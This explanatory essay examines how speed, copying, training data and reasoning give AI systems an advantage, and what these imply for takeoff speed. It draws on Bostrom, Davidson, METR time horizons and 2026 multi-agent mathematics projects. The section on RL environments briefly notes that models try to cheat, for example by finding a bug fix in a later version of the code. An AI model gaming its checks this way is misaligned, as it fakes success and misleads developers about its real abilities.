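# Computation, data and reasoning as sources of AI advantage, and what they imply for takeoff speed

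## What counts as an advantage, and what takeoff speed means

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that greatly outdoes "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

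Good's definition doesn't specify why the machine is better. It might work through the same ideas as a human engineer a thousand times faster, or run as a hundred thousand copies at once. It might know every engineering paper ever published. Or it might reason better than any engineer, without more time or reading. Speed, number of copies, training data and quality of reasoning are all sources of advantage, meaning properties that let an AI system outperform people or other AI systems. Whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and how fast, may depend on which of these the machine relies on.

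### How developers make and run a model

Most leading AI systems today are large language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pre-train the network to predict the next word or word fragment in passages of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some skill at solving problems. The computation required grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so training a model of a given size on more data also takes more computation.

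Developers can plan such a run because of scaling laws. A scaling law describes the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, text and compute grow. Developers can therefore use measurements on small models to forecast the error of a much larger one fairly well. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that training can still remove, so equal reductions in error require ever larger multiples of the inputs. Scaling laws cover only prediction error, and developers cannot use them to forecast directly when a model will be able to debug a program or prove a theorem.

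Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. Developers build RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. People supply the tasks and the scoring, but the model generates the attempts it learns from, which takes up much of the compute. The method needs a score that is easy to compute and hard to game. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to use when people can't say exactly what counts as success, or find out only much later, as when a scientist decides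 what to study next.

Inference means running the finished model. Its parameters no longer change, and new information reaches it only through its current input, such as a document, a search result or the earlier part of a conversation. Learning from that input is called in-context learning. Developers use training compute to make the model, and they or their customers use inference compute to run it. The amount of inference compute determines how many copies can run and how long each can reason. With a fixed stock of chips, an operator can run a thousand copies that reason briefly or ten copies that each reason a hundred times as long.

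A model may solve a hard problem because of something in its pre-training text, reasoning habits it developed through reinforcement learning, or a very large amount of inference compute, and the answer alone rarely shows which.

### One person, an organisation, or another AI system

"Better than humans" can mean better than one person or, a much higher standard, better than many people working together. Good used the single-person standard. Against one person, every source of advantage counts, since a human expert reads a few thousand books at most and can't be in two places at once.

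A company or a scientific field already has many people working in parallel, and together they know far more than any one of them. Running many copies and having read widely therefore give an AI system less of an advantage over an organisation than over a person. Speed may give it a greater advantage over an organisation. The online reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them, and gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can step in at once, but the company may have needed months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there.

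This difference matters for Good's argument because large organisations design chips and AI models, so a machine could outdo the cleverest engineer without outdoing the industry that built it. Software copies easily, so one such machine could soon become a large staff. But the explosion would then depend on having enough inference compute to run the copies, which Good's premise about a single clever machine does not include.

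Two AI systems share much of what separates them from people, since both run on chips and have usually read much the same public text. Their advantages over each other come from differences in their developers' compute, algorithms and private data. A lead over other AI systems is weak evidence of a lead over people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

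### The time horizon

The best-known measure of AI against one person is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest took eight hours and asked for code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts, then ran each AI system about eight times per task and fitted this curve:

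P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the model has an even chance of succeeding.

By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes, a doubling roughly every seven months. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because few of the tasks were long enough to test such a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks readings above 16 hours on that set of tasks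 as unreliable. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some tenfold increases in horizon are also much easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily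 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its ordinary horizon. The horizons also compare models with people who are new to the work. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

The time horizon is useful here mainly because it excludes the advantages of speed and extra copies. METR reports that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, but this does not lengthen their horizon. Extra copies do not lengthen it either, because METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which anyone could split up, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A longer horizon therefore reflects what a single run can do with its knowledge, reasoning and allowance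 of inference compute.

The measure doesn't show how much each of those contributed, though Kwa and colleagues offer a hint. They read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of the 31 runs, and o1 did so in only 2 of the 32. That looks more like better reasoning than more knowledge, but the sample is small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks.

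### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard account of how a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's online wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo. It can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

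Speed, collective power and quality correspond fairly closely to the sources of advantage. Speed comes from computation, collective power from the number of copies and how well they work together, and quality from reasoning. Copies also depend on computation, since each one needs chips to run on. Speed and numbers still differ, because adding copies helps only with work that can be divided into parts, and the parts have to communicate. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

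Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one. In his terms, the forms share the same indirect reach but differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at now. If that is right, the starting form does not limit what AI can eventually do, but it can still affect how long AI takes to get there.

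This scheme has no separate form for data. Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds includes better memory and the ability to share memories between systems, but these concern keeping and passing on knowledge more than acquiring it. Knowledge can raise quality, since a system that has absorbed the whole medical literature can make connections that no single doctor could, but classing it under quality would hide a difference that matters for growth. Suppose two systems perform equally well, one because it trained on ten times as much text and the other because it learned ten times as much from each page. The first stops gaining when the text runs out, and a rival can catch up by obtaining the same text, while the second keeps its advantage on new material.

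### Two ways to measure takeoff speed

Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 6*, the next part of the same reading guide, discusses how fast that might happen. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Tom Davidson chose an earlier starting point. He measured the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. To automate a task by this definition, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough inference compute to run the copies needed to replace everyone now doing it. Davidson conceded that the 20% starting point is "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

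A rival measure, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This test compares successive doubling times, so it needs no starting point. Davidson's fuller *Takeoff speeds report* divides each doubling time by the next. If doubling times fall from 24 years to 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. His table of world output from 5000 BC onward has no ratio above 2.7.

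Economic output can lag far behind AI capability because of regulation or a shortage of physical equipment. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while technology and physical capital stay fixed. A takeoff that is fast when measured by capability can therefore be barely visible in economic measures.

Even with a single measure, the choice of end points can settle the verdict. Take an invented path for AI ability:

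| Year | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Automate 5% of cognitive tasks |
| 6 | Automate 20% |
| 9 | Automate 50% |
| 10 | Automate 100% |
| 10.5 | Produce ten times the cognitive output of all people |

People who agree about every row of the table can still describe the takeoff speed differently, because they choose different end points. Someone who measures from 5% to 100% gets ten years and may well call the takeoff slow. Davidson's end points give four years. Someone who measures from full automation to ten times human output gets six months, which almost everyone would call fast.

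Real forecasts have the same problem. Davidson's median guess in 2023 was three years from 20% to 100%, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected the stretch from full automation to superintelligence, which is closer to Bostrom's takeoff, to take less than a year. His sequence of doubling times can also be classified in conflicting ways. Annual growth passes 5% when the 8-year doubling begins and 20% when the 2-year doubling begins. The change takes eight years in calendar time, but the ratio of 4 between those doublings counts as fast.

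Davidson's model takes compute and software as its inputs and leaves out data and RL environments, much as Bostrom's scheme does. When AI pulls ahead of people, or one AI system pulls ahead of another, how fast the lead can grow depends on its source. A lead based on hardware can grow only as fast as companies add chips and power, and one based on data only as fast as someone can collect or generate more. Better reasoning might help produce still better reasoning, but how quickly is harder to estimate than the other two rates.

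## Speed, memory and copying

A machine that reasoned no better than a person could still have an advantage from running on a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. The first five come from hardware and the other five from software. Bostrom was writing about any future digital mind, so the last column of this table compares his list with the models in use in December 2026.

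| Advantage | Bostrom's comparison | Do today's models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computing elements | Neurons fire at up to about 200 Hz; processors run at about 2 GHz | In part: the chips are fast, but each word takes millions of clock ticks |
| Internal communication | Nerve signals travel at 120 m/s or less; light travels at 300,000,000 m/s | Yes: one model can run across many linked chips |
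| Number of elements | The skull limits a brain to under 100 billion neurons; a computer can fill a warehouse | In part: extra chips allow more copies or longer reasoning, but a larger model needs new training |
| Storage | People hold four or five items in working memory | In part: capacity is vast, but models use it unevenly |
| Reliability and lifespan | Brains tire within hours and decay over decades | In part: models don't tire, but they can lose track of long projects |
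| Editability | Software is easier to vary than brain tissue | In part: developers can retrain a model but can't rewrite one skill precisely |
| Duplicability | Copies are quick and exact; a child starts out knowing nothing | Yes |
| Goal coordination | A "copy clan" shares one goal | In part: copies follow shared instructions but coordinate poorly as equals |
| Memory sharing | A billion copies could pool what they learned every hour | Mostly no, except during training |
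| New modules | A machine could have built-in circuits for engineering, as people have for vision | In part: specialised systems exist, mostly as separate programs |

Two years before Bostrom's book, Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed similar advantages, grouped under hardware, self-improvement and co-operation. It also listed handicaps of human thinking, such as the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Sotala thought a machine might never have these biases, but language models have picked up some of them from human writing.

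According to Sotala, speed and copying depend on plentiful hardware, while most of the other advantages depend on having a mind that someone can understand and modify. Hardware has since become far more plentiful, but developers still understand little of what happens inside a large neural network. This explains much of the pattern in the table. Developers can copy a model perfectly and test many variants side by side, but they can't edit its internals to make it better at geometry.

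In *Where AI Provides Value*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders use a shorter list: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Scale means doing a person's task in millions of places at once, such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor to a website. Scope means breadth of ability, which depends heavily on training data. Sophistication means weighing more factors than a person can track. One of their examples is AlphaFold2, a model with 93 million parameters that predicts the shapes of proteins. It resembles one of Bostrom's new modules, but it is a separate program that a human biologist can use as easily as a language model can.

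### Clock speed and thinking speed

Bostrom's figures for the speeds of neurons and processors differ by a factor of ten million. No machine thinks ten million times faster than a person, because a processor completes only a few elementary steps, such as multiplications, per clock tick, and a thought takes an enormous number of these steps. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running billions of them at once.

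A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses, which can mean hundreds of billions of operations. Chips do many of these at once, but the network has on the order of a hundred layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The model also can't start the next token until it finishes the current one. The chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and a faster clock doesn't speed that up.

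A recent project gives a rough figure for the resulting speed. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents (models that run in a loop with tools, such as the ability to run code) to work on a famous problem about fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, each averaged 41 tokens a second, or about 1,800 English words a minute. That is about 12 times as fast as people speak (roughly 150 words a minute) and 45 times as fast as they type (perhaps 40). Even so, a 2 GHz clock would tick some 50 million times for every token an agent produced.

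The 41-token figure includes time that agents spent waiting for tools, so the model itself writes faster. Operators can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

Even these ratios overstate the lead in thinking speed. Much of a model's output is intermediate reasoning that a person would do silently, and silent thought may be much faster than speech. A better comparison is the time taken to finish a whole task. METR found that AI systems were several times faster than people on tasks the systems completed successfully. That is still a large advantage. Sotala calculated that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

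### Holding on to a long project

A current model can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, while human working memory holds four or five items. For long-term storage, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain holds about a billion bits. A model with 100 billion parameters at eight bits each takes up 800 times as much.

Large storage has not made models good at keeping track of long projects. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had teams of Claude agents try to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, the first correct one, leaves out many steps that Lean requires. The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively.

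The researchers solved this by switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a record, outside the model, of every theorem statement in the project and the links between them. An agent could look up what the others had already proved and which statement needed work next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, describes it as a single tree of statements joined by Lean proofs. Dozens of agents using it finished in 11 days, after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. People gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

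So the models had the storage capacity that Bostrom describes as an advantage, but like a human team, they needed a well-organised shared notebook to benefit from it. They did have the stamina he describes, since few people could work on such a project day and night for 11 days.

### Sharing memory between copies

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each has everything any of them learned in the past hour. He added that direct transfer works only between minds that store information in the same format. Copies of one language model do so because their parameters are identical.

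A running copy learns only in context, so it loses whatever it picks up on the job when the operator clears its input. An operator can duplicate a running copy exactly, along with everything it has read so far, and set the duplicates to different tasks. Recombining them is harder. If two copies have each read a thousand different documents, no standard method merges what they have learned into one copy. One can write a summary for the other to read, but the summary leaves out detail and takes up room in the reader's input. Human colleagues share knowledge in much the same way, but more slowly.

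Training comes much closer to what Bostrom described. Developers run many copies of a model on different batches of text and combine the resulting adjustments, so every copy finishes each step with the same parameters. They can also save records of a model's work and use them to train the next version. That takes far longer than an hour, and developers must first work out which records are worth learning from.

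Once a better version exists, though, a developer can upgrade every copy at once, whereas no employer can make 10,000 staff more capable overnight. OpenAI was still training its model during the fluid-flow project and moved the agents to an improved version partway through.

### The case for copies as a group

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that even people who expect human-level AI soon focus too much on how clever a single model will be, and that the larger advantages are collective. Training a human expert takes a firm years, and the expertise stays with one person. With AI workers, a firm pays for the training once and spreads the cost over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give each of them far deeper expertise. It can also copy a whole team whose members are known to work well together and assign the copies to a thousand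 projects.

Patel's main example is an AI chief executive that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. Some copies would be smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The copies would exchange internal numerical representations instead of words, with almost no misunderstanding. Firms would evolve much as organisms do, because a successful firm could reproduce itself exactly. Human firms can't do this because much of what makes them work is in the heads of particular people.

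Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and it concerns future systems that can do nearly anything a person can. Copying already works as described, but merging mostly doesn't, for the reasons above. In the subtitle of a later essay, from June 2025, Patel calls continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) "a huge bottleneck".

Copies might also gain an advantage from sharing goals. Large human groups suffer from free riders, because each member does all the work of their own contribution but receives only a small share of the benefit. Sotala suggested that identical copies with no self-interest could co-operate perfectly. This may not be so simple, according to a commentary published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, because some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine.

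Experience so far supports the doubt, though the cause seems to be a lack of skill more than selfishness. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they have to work as long-lived equals with no fixed hierarchy. Prove2Me probably helped because it turned a sprawling collaboration into thousands of separate requests.

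Copying adds more to takeoff speed if plenty of hardware is available when a capable model arrives. Sotala describes a "hardware overhang", in which chips accumulate faster than the software improves. The first capable program could then run as a huge number of copies straight away, causing a jump in the size of the workforce. Running more copies also leaves fewer chips for longer reasoning, which Schneier and Sanders describe as a trade-off between scale and sophistication.

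### Limits on what more copies add

Identical copies with identical instructions tend to try the same things. Suppose one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If 100 copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If they all do exactly the same thing, the chance stays at 1%. Real copies fall in between, because models' output is usually partly random and operators can give copies different instructions. For example, OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down.

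Copies also share mistakes. If a model picked up a false belief in training, every copy has it, so a copy that checks another's work may approve the error, and a majority vote among copies won't remove it. Members of a human team have some protection because their educations and careers differ. In formal mathematics, Lean provides protection by checking proofs without relying on the model's judgement. A firm of copies would have no such check when choosing a business strategy.

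Some steps have to wait for others. Let f be the fraction of a job that n workers can share, with the rest left to one worker. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Sotala applies to digital minds, gives the resulting gain in speed:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If workers can share 95% of the job, 100 of them finish it about 17 times as fast as one worker. Ten thousand finish it only 20 times as fast, because the 5% they can't share takes up nearly all the time. Sotala adds that larger teams often take on larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner.

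The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills some 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the whole proof in Lean. They produced 43.1 million lines and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so there may have been nearly as many people as agents.

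Putting a known proof into Lean suits a team of copies unusually well, because the work splits into thousands of small pieces and Lean checks each one. Even so, speed rises more slowly than the number of copies. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, an earlier project led from Tsinghua University that proved four theorems on the way to the same classification. Its network contained 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depended on the one before had 458 steps. If every statement took equally long to prove, unlimited workers could finish about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. A limited number of workers may explain part of the gap, but the system also makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time.

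The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives a second comparison. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in November. Anthropic puts the time at 30 hours, about nine times as fast as the earlier 11-day run by dozens of agents. The second team had between 10 and 40 times as many agents, but it also had a newer model and different tools, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the extra agents.

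Outside mathematics, much of the waiting is for physical processes. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on trials in patients, infinitely fast researchers would still need six years. Sotala finds the same limit in the "speed explosion", an old scenario in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner. Each round can get shorter only until building the machines takes up most of the time. Patel's automated firms would have to wait too, because they can learn whether a plan was any good only from customers. AI research also has to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips.

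### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's fluid-flow project avoided most of these limits because it needed no laboratory and Lean could check the answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

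On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few other problems. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid at rest can break down in this way under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running. That is roughly a ceiling, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. The figure shows how much work a company can now do in four days. No university could recruit 10,000 specialists, reassign them between problems at a moment's notice and dismiss them all within a week.

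It was also cheap for its size. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives putting the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that is $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour, although the unreleased model may cost more to run.

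The 100 years come to about 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years to work at 2,000 hours a year. The agents wrote the equivalent of about 100 billion words, and someone who talked without pause through every working day would need more than 5,000 years to say them. None of these figures estimates how long mathematicians would have taken, because there is no fixed way to convert hours of an agent's work into hours of a mathematician's.

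The run of 10,000 agents looks more like a very wide search with occasional pooling of results than like the synchronised copies that Bostrom imagined. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes, with some 48,000 tokens of other output between messages. OpenAI's staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights and put them into new prompts.

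People also helped to direct the search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The company started after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, which suggested they were within reach. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI tools, including Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, in which case some of the advantage came from data.

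The run also doesn't show how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the quality of the model. Alongside the prize problems, OpenAI had tried some it considered easier, including the matching question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours, even with no outside force on the fluid. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, and OpenAI then gave the solution to the larger team as a starting point. The Euler team was no larger than the one that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so the new model's reasoning may have mattered more than the number of copies. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the Navier–Stokes problem to 10,000 copies of an older model and to 100 copies of the new one.

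## Knowledge gained from training data

Each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents started the fluid-flow project having learned from more mathematics, physics and computer code than a person could read in a lifetime. Learning from so much material, across so many fields, gives AI models a data advantage over people. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom, a South Korean company, assembled about 10 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific text for one model. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 100,000 years to finish it all.

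The breadth of this material matters as well as the amount, because a model can draw on cardiology, pharmacy and law in a single answer. A hospital employs experts in all three fields, but they have to realise that they need each other and then find time to talk.

### Three meanings of access to data

People often say that AI has "access to" more data than humans do. They may mean what the model learned in training, what it can look up while working, or private data that others can't get. For example, a model drafting a contract for a lawyer knows the general law from training and can look up a ruling from last week. It can follow the firm's own drafting habits only if the firm shares its files.

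Knowledge from training is available immediately, even when nobody thought to search for it. For example, a model can suggest a rare disease that the doctor had not considered. But models sometimes get facts wrong when recalling them, and this knowledge stops when training ended.

Looking things up gives exact and current information, but it works only if the model searches for the right thing, and the results take up room in its input. A person with the same search engine can find the same page, so the model's main advantage is reading speed.

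The owner of private data can train a model on it or let the model search it. *Rethinking the Data Moat*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, mentions that Google's parent company, Alphabet, bid for Spirit Airlines' data in a bankruptcy auction. Such data may help a developer compete with other developers, but it gives less of an advantage over people, because the airline's staff already knew how the airline worked.

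### How developers produce training data

For pre-training, developers put much of their effort into choosing which web pages to keep. They reduce each page to plain text, then remove low-quality pages using simple rules or a small model that recognises useful text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they also delete duplicates because a model may otherwise memorise repeated passages.

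Filtering has improved a great deal. OpenWebText, a collection from 2019, kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. UltraFineWeb (2025) started from scrapes of the whole web and used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Patel's website, trained small models on collections from different years. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while six years of better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were fairly easy, though, and large models may gain less from filtering because they have room to absorb poor text as well.

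Developers also use models to write synthetic training text for other models. Often a model rephrases web pages, for example as teaching material or as questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different prompts, models and source texts, then used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. Rephrasing can make facts easier to learn, but it adds no facts beyond those in the original page or in the model that rewrites it.

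Web pages rarely show how a professional does a job from start to finish, so developers pay experts to demonstrate. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that Mercor, a company that supplies this work, has more than 5 million experts in its network and that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings at such companies, including some for Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring guides. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this spending is part of why models improve on benchmarks, along with larger models and clever research.

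RL environments let the model practise. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments. A typical environment is a working copy of Excel or Airbnb. The model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which software then compares with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, and most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create. Builders have to stop models from cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the same code.

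The tasks also need the right difficulty. Training works by comparing attempts, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. Developers can generate some tasks automatically. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, includes arithmetic with 11- to 13-digit numbers among its examples. The model's developers discarded open-ended problems with no unique final answer, which excludes much of what professionals do.

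### Reinforcement learning as a way of producing data

Patel argues that reinforcement learning is a way of using compute to produce training data. The attempts that pass the checker are worked solutions that no person had to write, and the model learns to reproduce them much as it learns to predict the next word of a web page.

The price of that data depends on how often the model succeeds. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, assumes 64 attempts per task of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task, or $7.50 per attempt. At that price, each correct solution costs $375 on average if 2% of attempts succeed, and $7.5 million if one in a million does. This is why Patel says reinforcement learning also needs huge numbers of expert demonstrations, which raise the success rate enough to make the search affordable.

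Patel's description is incomplete. Barber and Denain report that labs do save successful attempts and use them as ordinary data in other stages of training, but the model also learns from failed attempts, which training makes less likely to recur. And a checker that marks a proof right or wrong adds no new facts about the world. The model mostly gets better at using what it already knows, so this kind of training data can improve reasoning as well as add knowledge.

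### The amortisation argument

Hundreds of experts and thousands of practice tasks are an extravagant way to learn to format a document. Patel replies that the extravagance hardly matters, because developers can amortise the cost, or spread it over many uses. The argument has four premises:

1. A model needs far more examples and practice than a person does, so teaching it a skill is expensive.
2. The developer pays for the teaching once, and every copy of the model then has the skill.
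3. Customers use the skill in billions of sessions.
4. The tasks in those sessions are similar enough to the training tasks for the skill to carry over.

If all four hold, learning adds very little to the cost of each use:

cost per use = C/N + c

Here C is the cost of teaching the skill, N is the number of uses, and c is the cost of running the model once. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 practice tasks at $1,000 each. Mechanize estimates that a developer reuses each task five times, which brings the compute cost to $2,400 per task. The tasks and compute together cost $34 million, or 3.4 cents per use over a billion uses.

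The same method would be absurd for a person. Patel imagines a programmer who must read all the public code on GitHub to become competent. That programmer would grow old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. Patel takes the growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that many office tasks are common enough for the argument to hold.

It works badly for rare tasks, because N is small. If customers use the same $34 million skill only 500 times, each use costs $68,000.

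Tasks specific to one workplace cause a similar problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel agrees, but thinks it would not be worth the trouble, because the training would be specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides. The biologist's next small task would also need its own training.

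Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), makes the related point in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that no model inherently knows how a particular company does a task. Mercor sells a service to address this, training an existing open model further on the customer's own work. This could be worthwhile for an insurer with thousands of similar claims a day, but probably not for the biologist. A user can also describe local practice in the model's input without further training, but Patel thinks models still lack a reliable way to pick up such skills on the job.

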